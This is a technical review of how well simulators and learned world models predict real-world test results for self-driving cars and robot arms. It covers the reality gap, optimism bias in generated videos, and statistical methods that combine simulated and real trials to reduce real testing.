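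Waymo announced its own world model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes, according to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with laser pulses.

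Engineers control the model in three ways. They can specify driving actions that send the car along a different route through a recorded event, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can edit the scene layout to place other road users and change the roads and traffic signals. They can also use text to change the weather or the time of day, or to request an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

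The argument for this approach is that Genie 3 learned from a far wider range of video than any fleet records. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and events it considers almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

But Waymo's announcement contains only examples, with no benchmark, comparison with matching real drives or independent evaluation, and selected clips can't show how often the model goes wrong. Such checks matter most for the generated lidar data. Ordinary video shows what a tornado looks like but not how its dust scatters laser pulses, so the model has to extrapolate from Waymo's lidar recordings. Waymo could test this extrapolation by leaving a condition its cars have met, such as heavy rain, out of the training data and comparing the model's output with the real recordings.

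### Do policies rank the same in a world model as in reality?

Choromanski and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with real robots. They adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record as it moves. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy (the software that chooses the robot's actions) in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. These covered five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into a lunch bag. People judged the generated videos, and the researchers compared those judgments with the results of real tests. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

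The world model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. To measure the ranking, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order}]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If a simulator swaps two of eight policies whose real success rates are 50% and 60%, the result is 2 × 0.1/8 = 0.025. Swapping nearly equal policies therefore costs little.

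The researchers also changed the scenes with an image editor, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The world model predicted that the best policy would do slightly worse with extra objects on the table, worse still with a new background, and worst with an unfamiliar object to pick up. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. A perfect ranking would have an MMRV of zero, so at least one pair was in the wrong order.

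Three other studies report similarly high correlations with real results. *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested robots, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tested driving software.

| Study | Compared | Strength of correlation with real results | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One robot policy in changed scenes | 0.86 | Success rates too low |
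| *PlayWorld* | Robot policies of widely varying ability | 0.88 | Only 20 real trials per policy |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six robot policies | 0.98 | Policies did not respond to the generated images |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Six versions of a driving policy | 0.88 for dangerous lane changes, 0.84 for late braking | Developer's own test, with few versions |

The highest figure comes from the easiest test, in which the world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was given the sequence of actions the policy had produced and only had to show their result. That sequence may reveal the outcome, since a robot that has dropped a cup often reaches down for it again. A closed-loop test is harder because one wrong image can change every later action.

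Xiaomi's correlations are negative in the original (−0.88 and −0.84), presumably because a high score is good on one scale and bad on the other. With six versions, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99, so the test supports a relationship but leaves its strength uncertain.

The number of steps a learned simulator uses to generate each image can change how robot policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies inside five world models, which produce each image by removing noise in steps. Fewer steps make the test faster, but with only two, the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some of the models, the reverse of their real order.

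### Failed actions that look successful

A world model can rank policies well and still misrepresent their failures. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows it lifting the carton cleanly, probably because the training data consisted mostly of successes. Researchers call this tendency optimism bias.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and ran them to see which ones really failed. One publicly released world model gave 79% of 484 such failures a success score above 0.5, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance.

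Retraining the model on confirmed failures and successes lowered the 79% to 30%, though the average over four repetitions was 38%. But the retrained model also labelled more real successes as failures (38%, up from about 31%). In tests with a real robot arm, a world model retrained only on successes predicted success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 failed movements, compared with 10 for a model retrained with failures.

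The model learned more from the altered movements than from the same number of ordinary failures, probably because an altered movement starts from the same situation as a successful one and shows what difference the action made.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way robots fail. Its main comparison used a conventional simulator as the reference, so it measures agreement with that simulator, not with reality. The best model's success rates for five policies had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference, but the correlation was only 0.05 for the stage at which each policy failed. Repeating the tests in the reference simulator gave 0.94 and 0.90, so random variation explains little of the gap. In one task, the robots failed mostly while grasping a block in the reference simulator but mostly while placing it in the generated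 video, so a developer who relied on the video would try to fix the wrong skill.

The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, the success rate dropped from 100% to 0% when they turned a bottle another 20 degrees. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change in success rate. Some understatement is expected, because the researchers chose pairs with large changes in success rate, where an inaccurate prediction is more likely to be too small than too large. But the way they chose the pairs doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction of the change wrong.

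This matters when a search uses the score to find failures. If turning the bottle seems to lower the score by 20 points instead of 100, the search has a much weaker signal, and if turning it seems to raise the score, the search will avoid turning it.

World models can make tasks either too easy or too hard. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it compared made tasks too easy, but the Veo simulator made them too hard. In *PrimeSim* (2026), which also used a conventional simulator as its reference, one world model underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while another was within 7 points of the reference for all eight. Testers therefore cannot apply the same correction to every world model and have to measure each one's error with paired tests.

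A realistic picture also doesn't guarantee a correct outcome. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared generated and real robot runs and found that a generator's faithfulness to the robot's actions over a long run matters more than its short-term visual realism.

The oracle, which decides whether a test passed, can also introduce errors. A hand-built simulator records where every object is, but a generated video has to be judged from its images. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the automatic judge was more lenient than people and sometimes reported success or near success when the scene had barely changed. It did correctly identify some videos in which objects fell apart or changed shape after the robot touched them.

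### Unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar physics

The evidence for broad video training is strongest for tests that depend on recognising something. Choromanski and colleagues asked a robot to pick up a pink brush that was not in its training data, and the generated video showed it reaching for a more familiar banana. A generator only needs to depict both objects to expose this mistake, because the robot makes it before touching anything.

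The researchers also searched for dangerous behaviour in generated scenes. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to close it. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers repeated the tests with real props. These examples do not show what share of the predicted dangers are real, but they show that a generator can find hazards that would be risky to look for with people present.

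The evidence for learned generators is weakest when the outcome depends on physical contact. Choromanski and colleagues found that small objects were difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Their runs lasted only eight seconds. A generated elephant on the road may be good enough to test whether a car detects it, but less suitable for testing whether the car can pass safely, since that depends on how elephants react to cars.

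Hand-built simulators also get unfamiliar physics wrong, but an engineer can inspect the rule for tyre grip and correct it. With a learned generator, the tester has to find errors by comparing its output with real examples, which are scarcest for rare events.

For now, a learned generator is better suited to screening than to replacing other simulators. It can run many unusual scenes cheaply, and the tester can repeat the predicted failures in a physics-based simulator or with real equipment. Because the generator is biased toward predicting success, the tester should also repeat a sample of the predicted successes, especially in scenes close to a known failure.

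## Do failures found in simulation occur in reality?

Many failures found in simulation also occur in reality, but in published comparisons some never happened on the real vehicle, and some real failures did not appear in the simulator. The comparisons are small, and few record how often a full-size car passes or fails.

### Sources of the gap

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six parts that can each be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the car's motion, and the computer that runs the driving software. The table groups the errors in these parts by source and gives an invented example of how each could affect the cyclist test.

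| Source of the gap | What differs in simulation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Surfaces and shadows look too clean | The detector finds the simulated cyclist but not the real one |
| Sensor physics | The camera lens produces no glare | Headlights behind the cyclist cause no trouble |
| Vehicle dynamics | The tyres grip too well | The simulated car stops in time |
| Behaviour of others | The cyclist never hesitates | The car never has to change its plan |
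| Timing and hardware | The software runs faster than it does in the car | The simulated car brakes earlier |

Each of these errors can also make the simulated test too hard. Even a small error can change the result when the outcome is close. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so if a simulator leaves out that much delay, the simulated car may stop a metre short of a cyclist whom the real car would hit.

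How accurate a simulator has to be depends on the test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans and steers but unsuitable for testing its perception or the timing of its hardware. The practitioners found reflections, shadows and materials difficult or expensive to reproduce. They also said that the neural network tested in simulation can differ from the one in the car, because developers often compress it before installing it and then have to repeat the simulated tests on the compressed version.

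### Spurious failures and missed failures

These errors can produce a spurious failure, which the real system would not have, or hide a failure that the real system does have. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the results false alarms and false confidence. (A search can also return failures that don't count for other reasons, such as crashes that no driver could avoid.)

A spurious failure wastes engineers' time and may lead them to "repair" something that worked, but they usually try to reproduce a failure before fixing it, so they have a good chance of noticing that it is spurious. A missed failure is worse for safety because it can reach the road. It is also harder to detect, because it looks like any other pass and there are usually far too many passes to repeat on a real vehicle.

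With a stricter pass mark, simulation misses fewer real failures but reports more spurious ones. This is often worthwhile, though it only helps if the cases that fail in reality came close to failing in simulation.

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) re-ran simulated failures with a full-size car at the GoMentum test track. They had built a digital copy of the track's streets from laser scans and photographs. The simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln, both ran version 3.5 of the Apollo driving software.

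In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied the delay between the car and the pedestrian setting off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car would be within 0.4 metres of the bumper in an unsafe run.

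The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe. They had drawn every parameter evenly from its range, so the 2% does not measure how often real pedestrians would be in danger. They then chose seven cases to test on the track. Two were failures, three were marginal (safe, but with similar cases that failed), and two were safe with only safe cases around them.

On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. The table shows the closest approach in each case.

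| Case | In simulation | On the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

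Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of marginal and safe cases, 14 stayed safe. If the simulation had no predictive value, at least five of the six unsafe runs would have been predicted failures less than 1% of the time.

The figure of 5 in 8 is very imprecise. The ends of its 95% interval are the values of $p$ at which a result at least this high, or at least this low, would occur only 2.5% of the time:

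$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are 24% and 91%. Even this interval treats the runs as independent, when they were repeats of only two cases.

Simulation did not predict the unsafe run of Marginal 3. The car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation, and the researchers describe it as a very near miss. The other two runs of the same case, at 5.73 and 6.36 metres, were close to the prediction. Raising the pass mark in simulation to 5 metres would not have caught the unsafe run, because Marginal 3 would still have passed. It would also have counted Marginal 1 and Marginal 2 as failures, although all seven of their track runs were safe.

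One missed failure in 15 runs is also more worrying than it sounds, because most simulated cases passed. About 26 of the 1,294 cases failed in simulation. If five-eighths of those are real failures, there are about 16. The 1,268 cases that passed would contain as many real failures if only 1.3% of them were unsafe in reality. By the 3/n bound, ruling that out would take about 230 safe runs.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded track data to find likely causes for the six unsafe runs. They blamed the collision on perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four runs, including the near miss, Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

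Part of the disagreement between track and simulator came from how the track tests were run. The researchers had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. To remove such differences, they took four runs with accurate position records, worked out the actual parameters, and simulated each run five times with those values.

The simulated paths were roughly the same shape as the real ones. They were 0.9 to 1.4 metres apart on average, but at the worst point the mismatch was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, and it was largest for the run with the collision. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The five simulations of each run differed from one another even though the simulator is deterministic, so Apollo or its connection to the simulator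 must have caused the variation. The researchers conclude that they could not yet derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

### Hundreds of tests with a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could run many more paired tests because their car was one-sixteenth of normal size. It drove around an 11-metre indoor track, and they built a copy of the car, track and room in a game engine. They trained each of three steering networks twice, once on images from the real track and once on images from the simulated one. All six resulting networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

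In this normal driving, the real and simulated steering angles were statistically indistinguishable. The cars' positions in the lane were not, and the real car took a less smooth path with more frequent corrections. The networks were also less certain of their answers on the real track, as measured by how much an answer changed when random parts of the network were switched off. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. (The real car could not measure its own position, so another network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.)

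Stocco and colleagues tried to cause failures by altering the camera images while the cars drove. They used 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each, which gave 285 paired tests across the three networks. The table below combines their published counts, which are inconsistent by a case or two.

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 61 | 25 |
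| Failed in simulation | 18 | 181 |

The overall failure rates were almost equal, at 70% in simulation and 72% in reality. But 43 tests had opposite results in the two settings, and these differences mostly cancelled out in the totals. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed in reality, and in 21 of those the real car left the track and could not get back.

Simulated and real results differed most when brightness and contrast changed. The simulated cars passed 18 of these 45 tests and the real cars only 7. Blur was also harder for the real cars, which passed 13 of 75 tests compared with 21 in simulation. With reduced image quality, such as coarser pixels, the real cars did slightly better, passing 35 of 45 tests compared with 30 in simulation.

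The networks' uncertainty in simulation partly predicted the missed failures. The simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, about half of the total, included 21 of the 25 real failures.

Adversarial attacks, which add a pattern to every image to mislead the network, worked better in simulation than in reality. Under attack, the real cars drove 14 of 36 laps without leaving the road, and the simulated cars only 4. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack. No attack did more damage in reality than in simulation, so they recommend running such tests in simulation alone. In their experiment, this would have missed no real failures, but 10 of the 32 simulated failures did not occur in reality.

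The real and simulated cars used separately trained networks, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator.

### The same software in four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this weakness by running identical software in every test, again on a small car indoors. It tested an end-to-end network, trained on real images, that turns camera images directly into steering commands. It also tested a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

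The study also ran two kinds of test that fall between simulation and reality. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moves around the room while its software receives simulated images. In a mixed-reality test, the software receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. The table shows how many runs ended in a failure.

| System and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
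|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, awkwardly placed obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, awkwardly placed obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The end-to-end network had only spurious failures on one track and only missed failures on the other, so no single correction to the simulated failure rate would have worked for both. On an easier track, where the obstacles were in plain view, both systems passed every test of every kind, so agreement on easy tests is poor evidence that a simulator will be accurate on hard ones.

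The mixed-reality column suggests that sensing was the main problem, since using real sensor data made the results agree with those from reality. The researchers confirmed this for the modular system by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality.

The simulated car also turned left 45% more tightly than the real car for the same steering command. But once the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 metres, down from 1.37 metres. This is probably because the car keeps checking its position and correcting its steering, which hides errors in the model of its motion. It cannot correct in the same way for an obstacle that its sensors never detected.

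### Real images and their synthetic twins

Two drives can differ for many reasons at once. A pair of single images can isolate the effect of appearance if both show the same scene. Leclerc and colleagues made such pairs by rebuilding simulated scenes with real objects, which takes a lot of work. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) did the reverse in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, generating a synthetic twin for each real image.

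1. Take a real street photograph with its label, a map that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person.
2. Give only the map to a generative network, which produces a new image with the same layout.
3. Run the system under test on both images and compare its mistakes.
4. If the results agree well enough across many pairs, take maps of rare scenes from a driving simulator, turn them into images with the same generator, and test the system on those.

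The fourth step is meant to give the rare scenes the same visual style as the pairs the tester has already checked.

The system under test was a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The researchers scored it for each class by

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap L|}{|P \cup L|}$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the network assigned to the class and $L$ is the set that really belongs to it. A perfect answer scores 1.

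The scores on real and synthetic images, averaged over all classes, had a correlation of 0.40 across 500 pairs and 0.46 across 15,000 further pairs, whose maps came from another network instead of people. The correlations for cars and pedestrians were about 0.7, which the researchers found encouraging. The synthetic score accounts for only about half of the variation in the real score when the correlation is 0.7, and for 16% when it is 0.4.

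For some classes, the network also confused different things on the synthetic images than on the real ones. The researchers trained a simple set of rules to distinguish mistakes on real images from mistakes on synthetic ones, using features of the network's output such as its uncertainty at the edges of objects. The rules were usually right, even for classes with similar real and synthetic scores, so similar scores are not evidence that the mistakes are the same.

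The label map marks a cyclist's outline but not a dark jacket or the glare of headlights, so the generator has to supply those details. The pairs are therefore better suited to testing for failures caused by the arrangement of a scene, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, than for failures caused by light or clothing.

### Full-size cars and newer systems

Evidence is thinnest for full-size vehicles, the systems that matter most. Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality published since 2018. Of these, 76 used a full-size vehicle and 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions, but only nine did both, according to the survey's lists. Only eight studies reported how often a system passed or a driver had to take over, and three of those used a full-size vehicle.

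Newer driving software is also rare in the survey. Eight studies tested a complete end-to-end system, and three tested one that uses a language model or similar model to reason. Companies may have better comparisons that they haven't published. The published error rates describe Apollo's software from 2019 and some small research networks, so they are a poor guide to 2026 driving systems. The closest evidence for current models comes from robot arms, where Choromanski and colleagues found that a learned simulator ranked policies well but underestimated their success.

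Comparing simulated and real tests can be informative even without a pass or fail result. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The researchers used simulation to choose where a real test would be least risky. The real car reached only 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. Measures of the path's shape still agreed, but others, such as the rate of turning, agreed only after the researchers corrected for speed.

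The comparison also exposed a fault in the simulator. Its errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because a real car leans more when it accelerates harder sideways. The researchers could not have found this fault from the simulated or the real data alone.

### Realistic images and matching results

Suppose a team has two renderers for the cyclist test. One produces photorealistic images but leaves out the glare of headlights in the lens, while the other looks like an old video game but gets the glare right. The second is the better simulator for this test because the glare makes the real detector fail.

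According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a difference between simulated and real images matters to a tester only if it changes how the car behaves, and the changed behaviour matters only if it turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. Most research stops at the first step. In their survey, 107 studies compared sensor data or the output of perception software, about three times as many as reported a safety outcome.

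They recommend running the same tests in simulation and in reality and publishing the full table of passes and failures, as in the one for the model car above. Overall agreement is not enough. Simulation and reality agreed in 85% of those tests, but a simulator that failed every test would have agreed in 72%. Two other shares are more useful:

$$\frac{\text{missed failures}}{\text{all real failures}} = \frac{25}{206} = 12\%, \qquad \frac{\text{missed failures}}{\text{all simulated passes}} = \frac{25}{86} = 29\%$$

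Two measures describe how simulated results can differ from real ones. One is the share of real failures that simulation would miss. The other is the chance that a system that passed a simulated test would fail the real one. That chance depends on how difficult the tests are, so a team can't apply a figure from hard tests to routine driving. The survey recommends reporting routine and borderline cases separately.

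A team that repeats only simulated failures on the track can find failures that don't occur in reality, but not real failures that the simulation missed. To find those, it also needs to repeat some tests that passed in simulation and choose at least some of them at random, since the near miss at GoMentum happened in a case where the simulated distance was comfortable.

Real tests of the same case don't always agree with each other either. Failure 1 at GoMentum was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so two of those runs picked at random have the same result only a third of the time. No simulator can match every run of such a case. A fairer comparison would be to repeat each case several times both in simulation and on the track, and compare how often it fails in each.

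The simulated and real failures should also have the same cause. If the simulated car at GoMentum had failed because it could not decide whether to yield, a developer could fix that fault, pass the simulated test and still have a real car that stops detecting the pedestrian for a second.

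## How much real testing does simulated testing still need?

In experiments with a robot arm, simulation has replaced a fifth to a quarter of the real tests needed to measure a system's average success rate, and a better simulator could replace more. Simulation replaces almost none of the real tests needed to show that a failure is very rare, unless the tester adds further assumptions. Both answers depend on paired tests, in which the tester runs the same situation once in reality and once in simulation.

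### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated cases. The tester picks 50 of these cases at random and repeats them with the real robot, which succeeds in 30 of them, or 60%. The simulated robot succeeded in 39 of the same 50 cases, or 78%. The simulator overstated the success rate by 18 percentage points in these cases, so the tester subtracts 18 from 80 and estimates a real success rate of 62%.

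Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the simulated score in case $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, $n$ is the number of paired cases and $N$ is the number of cases that run only in simulation. In the example it gives 0.80 + (0.60 − 0.78) = 0.62. The result is 2 points higher than the real score of 60% because the simulator found the 50 chosen cases slightly harder than the rest.

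The estimate is correct on average, even with a bad simulator, as long as the simulated cases represent real use and the tester picks the pairs from them at random. If the tester repeated only simulated failures and the real robot succeeded in 30% of them, the formula would give a success rate of 80% + 30% = 110%. A tester can still favour informative cases by weighting each pair's contribution to the correction, as in importance sampling.

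### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. One was a small network trained on 200 demonstrations with a tomato and tested on other objects. The other was π0, the general robot model, which they had trained further on seven objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. Another 2,100 or so objects came from a library and were used only in simulation. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

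Every experiment in the table used 60 paired trials.

| Test | Simulation-only trials | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-trained policy | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

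For the tomato-trained policy, 60 pairs gave as narrow a confidence interval as roughly 80 real trials would have given alone. (Each "trial" of this policy was the average of five real attempts with one object, so the 60 pairs took 300 attempts.)

In the last test, simulation could not help. The real robot's average score was 98%, so its results hardly varied. That left the simulator almost no variation to predict, and its errors only added noise. In general, according to Badithela and colleagues, the correction helps only when the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. This is discouraging for safety testing, where a good system passes nearly every test.

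The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones. In simulation, π0 scored 0.82 on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra objects. The difference could be chance, but if the extra objects are harder, SureSim's estimate for the real objects is about 0.05 too low. Paired tests cannot detect this, because they measure only the simulator's error on the real objects.

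### Why correlation sets the saving

SureSim subtracts the whole of the simulator's measured error. A tester can instead multiply the simulated scores by a weight $\beta$, an older technique called control variates. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \beta^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is their correlation across cases. The best weight is $\beta = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, which leaves

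$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

The variance therefore falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, and so does the number of real tests needed for a given precision. The table shows how many real tests, combined with simulated ones, give the same precision as 100 real tests alone, assuming that real and simulated scores have equal variance.

| Correlation | With the best weight | With the full correction ($\beta = 1$) |
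|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real results saves a quarter of the real tests, and a correlation of 0.9 saves about four fifths. The full correction is almost as good at 0.9, but below 0.5 it is worse than ignoring the simulator. In the model-car tests by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, simulation and reality agreed 85% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.63 and is enough to save 40% of the real tests.

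*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that $k$ simulation-only cases and $n$ pairs achieve a fraction $k/(k+n)$ of the saving possible with unlimited simulation. Having as many simulation-only cases as pairs gives half of that saving, and having ten times as many gives 91%. Beyond that, more simulations add little, and only a better simulator can increase the saving much further.

The relevant correlation is between simulated and real results on individual cases for a single system. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 reported in studies of world models are for average success rates across policies or conditions. A simulator can get those averages right without correctly predicting which attempts will fail.

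Chance also limits how high the correlation can be. If the real robot succeeds 90% of the time in half the cases and 50% of the time in the other half, a simulator that predicted these probabilities exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcomes of single real attempts, and would reduce the number of real trials needed by 19%. Badithela and colleagues reduced the noise in the simulated results by averaging 20 runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point, which requires no extra real trials.

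A team also has to estimate the correlation from its own pairs. With 60 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.59, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.73, so the saving could be anywhere from about 16% to 54%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, says that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. Few laboratories could therefore show that one simulator predicts real results better than another. According to the review, testers can save more, without a simulator, by scoring a robot's progress instead of recording only success or failure. They can then establish in 18 trials a difference that would otherwise take 80.

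### Driving logs and a robot benchmark

Pairs of real and simulated results are easier to get in driving, because a team can replay each recorded drive in simulation. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, use such replays as control variates. They also train a small model to predict the real score from the simulated score and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation with the real score considerably, but the pairs used for training can't also be used for the estimate. In their best result, 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real samples, which requires a correlation of at least 0.91. In one of their three settings, the "real" result was also simulated, so road tests may not allow a reduction that large.

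Badithela and colleagues object that such confidence intervals depend on a variance estimated from few pairs and can be too narrow. When they tested this using one simulator in place of reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of pairs. When the researchers raised the confidence level, SureSim still gave narrower intervals than real tests alone, but control variates no longer did.

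*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds prediction-powered inference into MetaFine, a benchmark for delicate robot tasks. The platform chooses the paired cases, so a laboratory cannot select favourable ones. In a trial of the protocol, a robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped block. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each of two policies, repeated the real tests in three separate sets of 20 pairs, and used 300 further real attempts as the reference.

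| Policy | Reference | Real tests only, three sets | Corrected simulation, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π0 | 60% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The published pair counts suggest that the corrected estimates look much steadier largely by luck. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 (a correlation of about 0.32) and in 15 for π0 (about 0.48). With the best weight, simulation would save about 10% of the real tests for π0.5 and 23% for π0. MetaFine uses the full correction instead, and the difference between real and simulated results had a higher variance than the real results alone (0.31 against 0.22 for π0.5, and 0.25 against 0.24 for π0). By SureSim's condition, the correction should therefore have made both estimates slightly less precise. Three estimates per policy are too few to show that it made them steadier.

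### Betting on the next real test

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a method that needs no pairs. It starts with a set of different simulators, none of which has to match reality.

1. Before each real test, combine the simulators' predictions into an expected score $m$ and a variance $v$.
2. Bet that the real score will fall on the same side of the running estimate $\tau$ as $m$ does. The stake is $b = \lambda\,|m-\tau|/v$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\lambda$ sets how boldly to bet.
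3. Run the real test, and give more influence to the simulators that predicted it well.
4. Update $\tau$, which is the average of all real scores so far, each weighted by its stake.

Simulated scores determine how much each real score counts in the average, but are not themselves averaged. When the running estimate is close to the simulators' prediction, new real scores get less weight and barely change it. The method therefore tends to keep the estimate near the prediction. This helps if the prediction is nearly right, but it can keep the estimate wrong if all the simulators err in the same direction. Mahboob and colleagues prove that weighting beats a plain average only when it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

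The gambler's imaginary wealth is a check on whether the simulators have a real predictive advantage. If they have none, the chance of ending with 20 times the starting wealth is at most 5%. Growing wealth is therefore evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't give the probability that the estimate has improved.

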